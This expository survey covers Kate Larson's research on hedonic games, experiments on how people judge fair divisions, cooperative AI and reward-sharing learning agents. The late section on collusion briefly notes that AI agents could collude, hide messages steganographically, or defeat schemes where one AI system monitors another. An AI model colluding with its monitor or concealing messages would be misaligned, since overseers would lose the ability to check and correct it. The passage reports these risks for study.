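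Since lone agents account for the loss, Brânzei and Larson proposed a rule they named "No Man Left Behind". The agents start in the grand coalition, and a new group may break away only if it leaves nobody alone. Two unhappy neighbours can still leave, but they must take along any friends who would otherwise have nobody. They still have reason to go, because everyone in the new group is at most two links away from each of them, so both get at least 1/2. Every agent ends up in a coalition of at least two, average utility is above 1/4, and the gap is below 4. Because the rule forbids some departures, the outcome is stable only while the rule is enforced.

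### Later work on hedonic games

The core assumes that a group of any size can leave together. *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games* (Demeulemeester and Peters, 2024) limits this to groups of up to q agents. In fractional hedonic games, an agent values its coalition at the sum of its affinities for the members divided by the coalition's size. The paper proves that when affinities in these games are mutual, the worst gap is exactly 2q/(q − 1). The gap is 4 if only pairs can leave, 3 if groups of up to three can, and approaches 2 as q grows. The guarantee improves because larger groups can break up worse arrangements.

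They also asked how strong an incentive larger groups could still have to leave when no pair would gain by leaving. In a fractional game, at least one member of any larger group cannot more than double its utility by leaving. Brânzei and Larson's affinity games, which don't divide utility by coalition size, have a weaker limit that grows with the group and is a factor of 9 for a group of ten.

Other researchers have changed how distance enters the model. Flammini and co-workers generalised social distance games by letting any score replace 1/d. de la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line*, placed agents on a line instead of a network. Their example is marathon runners who want to train with others of similar pace, with the number of groups limited by the number of coaches. They tested stability against single agents changing groups and against two agents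 swapping places. Stable structures always exist in their versions of the game, but in most of them the worst stable structure can be worse than the optimum by any factor. When agents can only swap, the best stable structure is also optimal. A coach could then propose groups that are both optimal and stable, while runners who form their own groups might end up in much worse ones.

### Which divisions people consider fair

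When agents can divide money, a division can be stable and still seem unfair. The Shapley value is the usual standard of fairness, and d'Eon and Larson tested whether people agree with it. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had 75 participants in one experiment and 74 in another after removing careless answers. Participants saw different versions of the gold game, in which the fictional players Alice, Bob and Charlie had together collected 60 units of gold online. A table listed what each player and each pair could have earned, and participants used sliders to divide the gold.

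The first experiment had 11 games, most of them in sets of three with the same Shapley value. In one set, the game called Both is the original gold game, and the other two have the same Shapley value, (25, 25, 10):

| Game | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solo | 40 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 0 | 45 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 15 | 15 | 60 |

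C's weaker position shows only in what the players earn alone in the first game, and only in what the pairs earn in the last. Participants who followed the Shapley value would have given the same answer in all three games.

The most common answer in every game was 20 each, which at least 25 of the 75 participants chose. The other participants departed further from equality when the players differed in what they earned alone. In a game where A earned 40 alone, B and C earned 10 each, and every pair earned 60, 14 participants chose a division close to the players' solo earnings of (40, 10, 10), rather than the Shapley value of (30, 15, 15). When d'Eon and Larson moved half of A's advantage into the pairs, only three participants chose such a division. In the Solo game in the table, the players would have collected 90 separately, and A and B each gave up a sure 40 to join. Some participants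 may have wanted to compensate them for that.

For the second experiment, d'Eon and Larson designed 17 games, many of them with solo earnings that suggested a different division from the Shapley value. In one, A earned 10 alone while B and C each earned nothing, but B and C together earned 20 while A and C together earned only 10. This offset B's lower solo earnings, so A and B had the same Shapley value, 25. In this game and five similar ones, most answers lay between an equal division and giving everything to A. In six other games, A and B appeared equally strong from their solo earnings, although A's Shapley value was twice B's. Most participants favoured A and B over C in these games, and nobody chose the Shapley value in four of them.

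### Testing the axioms

d'Eon and Larson then checked the answers against the axioms behind the Shapley value. The sliders forced everyone to hand out exactly 60, so the experiments could not test whether people would use up the whole value. Symmetry held well. About 87% of the relevant answers gave equal amounts to players with equal contributions, and d'Eon and Larson found no significant difference between such players' rewards.

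The answers clearly violated the axiom that a player who adds nothing receives nothing. Only 11% gave such a player zero, and most gave a small round amount such as 5, 10 or 15, or an equal share of 20.

Additivity also failed, though the evidence is less clear. Some games differed only in how much each player earned alone, which rose by the same amount for everyone. Under additivity and symmetry, this change should not affect the division. The division stayed the same in 58% of comparisons, and most of those came from people who split equally. The shifts were statistically significant for two of the players in one set of games, but fell just short of significance in the other.

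More answers satisfied a weaker principle, that a player who never contributes less than another should not receive less. It held for 89% and 96% of answers in the two experiments. An equal division always satisfies this principle, so the many participants who split equally met it without needing to consider the contributions.

### Judges and players

D'Eon and Larson's results differ from those of the study whose approach they had adopted, de Clippel and Rozen's *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (2020, first circulated in 2013). De Clippel and Rozen also had impartial people divide money among three recipients. In their main treatment, the recipients were real people who earned items in a quiz. The items had value only in combination, so nobody could earn anything alone. The average division was close to a weighted average of the equal split (about 63%) and the Shapley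 value (about 37%). In a version about three musicians, the weight on the Shapley value was about one and a half times as large. Participants also gave money to recipients who added nothing, but their answers were consistent with additivity.

In one of their games, the three pairs of recipients could earn $80, $60 and $40, and all three recipients together could earn $90. The Shapley value is ($40, $30, $20), so the mixture gives about ($33.70, $30, $26.30). Under the mixture, the first two recipients would receive less than $64 between them, although they could earn $80 without the third. Even the Shapley value gives them only $70. The only division in the core is ($50, $30, $10), which is less equal than either of the others. A division that impartial people consider fair can therefore be quite unstable.

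The studies most likely disagree because of solo earnings. Every solo value in de Clippel and Rozen's games was zero, so their participants could not respond to the feature that mattered most to d'Eon and Larson's participants. D'Eon and Larson tried to fit a wider family of rules that includes the mixtures, but they could describe only 40% of participants to within a total error of 10 units of gold, and most of those participants always split equally. The two studies also differed in their participants and in whether real money was at stake, so solo earnings may not be the whole explanation.

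In both studies the participants were judges with nothing to gain from the division, so their answers show what onlookers consider fair. A player who could earn 40 alone might refuse a share that a judge thinks generous. The story used to present the game can also affect the answers. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants remarked that groups in online games usually split their loot evenly whatever each member contributed, and they suggested that a story about a merger between companies might lead to more calculated answers.

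People who did the work themselves reacted differently. *Applying Fair Reward Divisions to Collaborative Work* (d'Eon, 2019), a thesis that Larson co-supervised, reports on crowd workers who transcribed audio in groups and received bonuses. The workers rated both the Shapley value and payments in proportion to performance as fairer than equal pay. An equal split may be an easy answer for a judge with little information but less attractive to a worker who did most of the transcribing.

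d'Eon and Larson's proposal was to test axioms against people's answers and keep those that hold, even if they no longer single out one division. Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, keep the Shapley value and try to explain it better. Their method splits a game into simpler games whose divisions are easy to justify in words, then adds the payments up. That last step relies on additivity, so the explanation may not persuade people who, like many of d'Eon and Larson's participants, do not divide rewards that way.

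## Stable payments and agreements between AI agents, 2020 to 2026

After a group finds a good coalition structure and a division everyone accepts, its members still have to keep their word. Most of Larson's earlier papers assumed that they would. In 2020 she and seven co-authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, made keeping agreements one of the central problems of a proposed new field, cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defined the field as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. In 2021 Larson and five co-authors repeated the call for this research in a *Nature* comment titled "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground".

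### The cooperative AI agenda

Most real situations mix common and conflicting interests, but Dafoe and colleagues thought AI researchers had concentrated too much on games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side can gain only if the other loses. They roughly estimated that 10 to 15% of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent research went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

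They grouped the abilities that cooperation requires under four headings, which they illustrated with self-driving cars:

- **Understanding:** a car has to recognise that the driver beside it is trying to cross several lanes.
- **Communication:** a car that spots debris has to warn the cars behind it.
- **Commitment:** a driver waiting for a parking space might let others pass, but only if they can promise not to take it.
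- **Institutions:** a city can set a congestion charge that changes what all drivers have reason to do.

Better understanding or communication is sometimes enough to produce cooperation. If two researchers both want to work together but one doesn't know which problem the other prefers, they can settle it with a short conversation. Talking doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because both players already know everything relevant. In the version Dafoe and colleagues use, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

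If one player can make a conditional commitment, binding itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other can no longer get 1.5. It gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it cooperates.

### Making agreements hold

Some commitments are unconditional, as when a large firm adopts a technical standard and others follow. Conditional commitments can achieve more but are harder to arrange. One of the agenda's examples is a compact in which each participating US state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same.

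Dafoe and colleagues describe several ways to make a promise credible. An agent with a good reputation has something to lose by breaking its word. Agents can also hand the decision to a trusted third party, sign a contract that a court will enforce, or use software that carries out the agreement automatically. Dafoe and colleagues ask researchers to develop languages for writing such contracts and algorithms for deciding which commitments an agent should make.

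Many of these methods depend on institutions, a term that Dafoe and colleagues use for anything from an informal norm to a legal system. The scheme of random checks and fines that Sandholm, Larson and colleagues designed in 1999 would count as one. In their agenda, Dafoe and colleagues ask whether AI systems could design new institutions once people specify what the institutions should achieve.

The agenda's one direct link to cooperative game theory is the Shapley value, which it lists among the methods for sharing rewards fairly. Fairness matters because cooperation can break down when people feel that a division is unfair. A wider connection can be inferred, since cooperative game theory assumes binding agreements and the agenda includes the question of how agents can obtain them.

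Dafoe and colleagues also warn that cooperation within a group can harm everyone outside it. Criminals use reputation systems to trade with one another, and bidders in an auction can agree to keep the price down. The core doesn't account for this harm because it covers only the agents in the game. If the game consists of three sellers who fix prices, a division of the profits that lies in the core makes their cartel harder to break up, so buyers keep paying the higher price.

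### Learning agents that share rewards

In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), David Radke, Larson and Tim Brecht at Waterloo tested a simple institution in which teammates share their rewards. They used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They divided the agents into fixed teams of equal size and gave each agent the average of its team's rewards.

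In one experiment, 30 agents met in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating cost an agent c = 1 and gave its partner a benefit b of 2, 5 or 10. Each agent knew its partner's team but not its identity. If ν is the chance of meeting a teammate, Radke and colleagues calculate that an agent who does not yet know whom it will meet gains from cooperating only if

ν ≥ 2c/(b + c)

The calculation assumes that two teammates split their joint payoff. An agent then gains (b − c)/2 by cooperating with a teammate and loses c by cooperating with an outsider. The formula comes from comparing ν(b − c)/2 with (1 − ν)c.

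With five teams of six, ν was 1/5, below the threshold of 1/3 for b = 5 and 2/3 for b = 2, so the agents had reason to defect in both cases. They still quickly learned to cooperate with teammates. They defected against outsiders when b was 2, but learned to cooperate with them when b was 5. For benefits of 5 and 10, every division into teams of two or more earned about as much as full sharing among all 30 agents.

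The agents may have learned to cooperate because it paid off with teammates, then done the same with outsiders. Radke and colleagues suggest something close to this but did not test it. If they are right, the cooperation with outsiders depends on imperfect learning, and a more capable agent might learn to exploit them.

Full sharing did worse in a second game, Cleanup. Six agents live between an orchard and a river. Picking an apple earns 1, but apples grow only if someone cleans the river, which earns nothing. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than six agents who shared everything. Agents who kept their own earnings earned the least, because nearly all of them picked apples and left the cleaning to others.

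Radke and his co-authors then varied how much the agents shared. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, made each agent's reward a weighted sum of its own earnings, its team's average and the average of all agents. They tried 21 combinations of weights in Cleanup, with three teams of two and eight runs each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Weight on own earnings | Weight on team average | Weight on average of all six | Mean reward |
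| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

A little self-interest raised the mean reward by 33% over full sharing, and a strong focus on the team raised it by 30%. Under full sharing, four agents usually cleaned the river and two picked apples. In the second and third rows of the table, two cleaned and four picked.

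The weights help explain the difference. Under full sharing, an agent gets 1/6 from every apple, whoever picks it, so a cleaner has little incentive to learn to pick. If an agent instead puts a weight of 0.2 on its own earnings, it gets 0.2 + 0.8/6, or about 0.33, from an apple it picks and about 0.13 from an apple another agent picks. More agents then learn to pick, and the remaining cleaners still earn enough from the others' apples to keep cleaning.

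Full sharing was still the best possible arrangement in the prisoner's dilemma, where total earnings are highest when everyone cooperates. In Cleanup, the agents must also divide the work, which is harder to learn from a shared reward.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, examined why sharing rewards can help agents learn. In their simplest test, visiting one place gives no reward but makes one available at another. An agent on its own rarely learned to visit the first place and reached 25.2% of the best possible reward. Two agents that shared rewards reached 66.5%, because the agent at the first place could receive a share when its teammate collected the reward.

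Larger teams lose this advantage. When n teammates share rewards equally, each agent's reward includes only 1/n of its own earnings, and the rest depends on what the others did. Radke and colleagues prove that, as the team grows, the reward approaches a constant average, which gives an agent no information about its own actions. The best teams had two or four members in Cleanup and two to four in Neural MMO, a larger game where agents gather food and water.

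Sandholm and colleagues argued in 1999 that a merged coalition can be worth less than its parts because planning is harder in a larger group. These experiments give a similar result for learning, although the comparison is an inference. They do not test whether the teams were stable, because the researchers chose the teams and no agent could leave. If agents could leave, a skilled apple picker might have joined a better team.

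### Computing stable payments for large groups

An agent may leave its group if another would pay it more. Gemp and colleagues studied how to calculate payments in the least core, the payments that come closest to satisfying every coalition. The calculation has one condition for each of the 2ⁿ possible coalitions of n agents, so 100 agents produce more than 10³⁰ conditions. An earlier method by Yan and Procaccia samples some of the coalitions and solves a linear optimisation problem with only their conditions. Gemp and colleagues instead correct the payments in small steps.

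Their simplest algorithm starts with a guess at the payments and a fixed allowed shortfall ε, then checks the coalitions one by one. In the majority game, where any pair can earn 1, ε could be 1/3 and the first guess for A, B and C could be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

1. B and C must together receive at least 1 − 1/3, or 0.667. They receive 0.4, which is 0.267 too little.
2. The algorithm gives each of them half of the missing amount, so the payments become (0.6, 0.433, 0.233).
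3. These payments add up to 1.267, but only 1 is available. The algorithm moves to the nearest payments that add up to 1, which here means taking 0.089 from each agent. The result is about (0.51, 0.34, 0.14).

B and C are now only 0.178 short. As the algorithm keeps cycling through the coalitions, the payments approach 1/3 each, the only solution.

This version is too slow for large games because it must go through every coalition, and ε must be known in advance. A second version averages the corrections for a random sample of coalitions. The third, called Core Lagrangian, also searches for the smallest ε. It penalizes the remaining shortfalls and raises the penalty while they are too large, which moves payments towards underpaid coalitions and pushes ε up. When the shortfalls are small, ε falls again. Gemp and colleagues tested only Core Lagrangian.

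Gemp and colleagues used weighted voting games with 100 agents for their main test. Each agent has a weight, and a coalition earns 1 if its total weight reaches a quota and 0 otherwise. The majority game is the case of three agents, each with weight 1, and a quota of 2. The researchers gave Core Lagrangian and the sampled linear program the same computing time on 2,500 random games and measured the error as the largest shortfall among 50,000 sampled coalitions.

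Core Lagrangian had clearly smaller errors overall, but the linear program sometimes did better when the quota was close to half the total weight. The linear program also did better in a second kind of game, where a coalition earns the sum of the values of the links between its members. Gemp and colleagues therefore recommend considering both methods for new problems.

A small error measured on a sample of coalitions does not prove that payments are close to stable, because the sample can miss the coalitions with the strongest reason to leave. Suppose 100 agents have equal weights, the quota is 10 agents, and everyone receives 0.01. Any 10 agents receive 0.1 in total but could earn 1 on their own, a shortfall of 0.9. If each sampled coalition includes each agent with probability 1/2, a typical coalition has about 50 members and a shortfall of about 0.5. Even the smallest of 50,000 such coalitions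 would probably have about 30 members, so the measured error would be about 0.7 instead of 0.9.

Gemp and colleagues also used Core Lagrangian to study which features make games stable. In voting games with 15 agents, low quotas made the games unstable because many small coalitions could win. Very high quotas made them stable, since few coalitions other than the grand coalition could win. The team also studied networks of 32 agents, which resemble Brânzei and Larson's affinity games with money added.

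In their largest game, each of the 1,000 "agents" was a person's judgement of which of two chatbots had answered better. A coalition's judgements produced a ranking of the chatbots, and the coalition's value depended on how well that ranking predicted other judgements. Payments in the core can serve as prices at which data owners would be willing to supply their data. To compare the core with the Shapley value, the team removed the highest-paid data first and measured how much the predictions worsened. The core was better at finding important data in the housing and diabetes datasets, and the Shapley value was better for the chatbot judgements.

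Gemp and colleagues also argue for the core by citing d'Eon and Larson's finding that people depart from the Shapley value. This is weak evidence, because the most common answer in that study, an equal split, was also outside the core of the gold game.

### Collusion, coercion and limits on commitment

Dafoe and colleagues raise an objection to their own agenda, that better cooperation skills can also help agents do harm. An agent that understands others well can find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. The paper also cites research suggesting that firms may end up colluding without communicating when algorithms set their prices. Punishment complicates matters further because cooperation often depends on the threat of it, as in a legal contract.

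They reply with the hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm, and they give three arguments for it. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that should be smaller in total. Second, improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. Third, larger cooperative groups seem historically to have done better than smaller groups that lived at others' expense.

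Whether cooperative skills do more good than harm depends largely on how widely they spread. If sellers learn to coordinate before buyers do, they gain at the buyers' expense, and the first agents to learn coercion face opponents who cannot yet resist it. The historical argument is also incomplete, since a large state can cooperate well internally and still wage war on its neighbours. Dafoe and colleagues leave open when the benefits outweigh the harm.

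"Open Problems in Cooperative AI", a 2020 paper Larson co-wrote, suggests giving priority to skills that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. Contracts that need everyone's consent may be safer than commitments an agent can make alone, because nobody consents to being threatened. However, consent within a group does not protect outsiders, such as the customers of a cartel whose members agree to fix prices. Each member would still gain by undercutting the others, and courts generally refuse to enforce such agreements, so the sellers have trouble trusting one another and buyers benefit. If AI agents could bind themselves without a court, buyers might lose that protection.

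In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can fail: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Larson was one of the report's advisers, though that does not mean she agrees with every claim in it.

The section on collusion covers markets and steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Collusion could also defeat safety schemes in which one AI system checks another. The designers of such a scheme want any coalition between the two systems to be unstable.

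Hammond and colleagues still see the lack of credible promises as an obstacle to joint gains, but they also list extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers. An agent that cannot go back on its word is a reliable partner, but it will also carry out a threat or a mistaken promise. Their proposed research includes keeping humans involved and limiting agents' power to commit themselves.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, treats multi-agent risks as a separate category that includes conflict and collusion. One expert suspected that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents. Another comment described multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a separate risk.

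In the interview AIhub published in January 2026, Larson added that agents with similar interests can still reach a very bad outcome if they slightly misread each other's intentions. She thought this could be more serious with large numbers of AI systems that react very quickly, and called for safeguards. She was also interested in language models that negotiate, and asked how agents whose actions are text would change the algorithms and models that researchers have relied on.

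Larson and her colleagues have explored whether agents who discuss a decision carefully can then use a simple voting rule instead of a complicated one that few people understand. She would also like to use machine learning to find new rules for groups, which she and the 2020 agenda call institutions, but she had no concrete results yet. Such rules would have to keep working while the agents learn and the rules themselves change.
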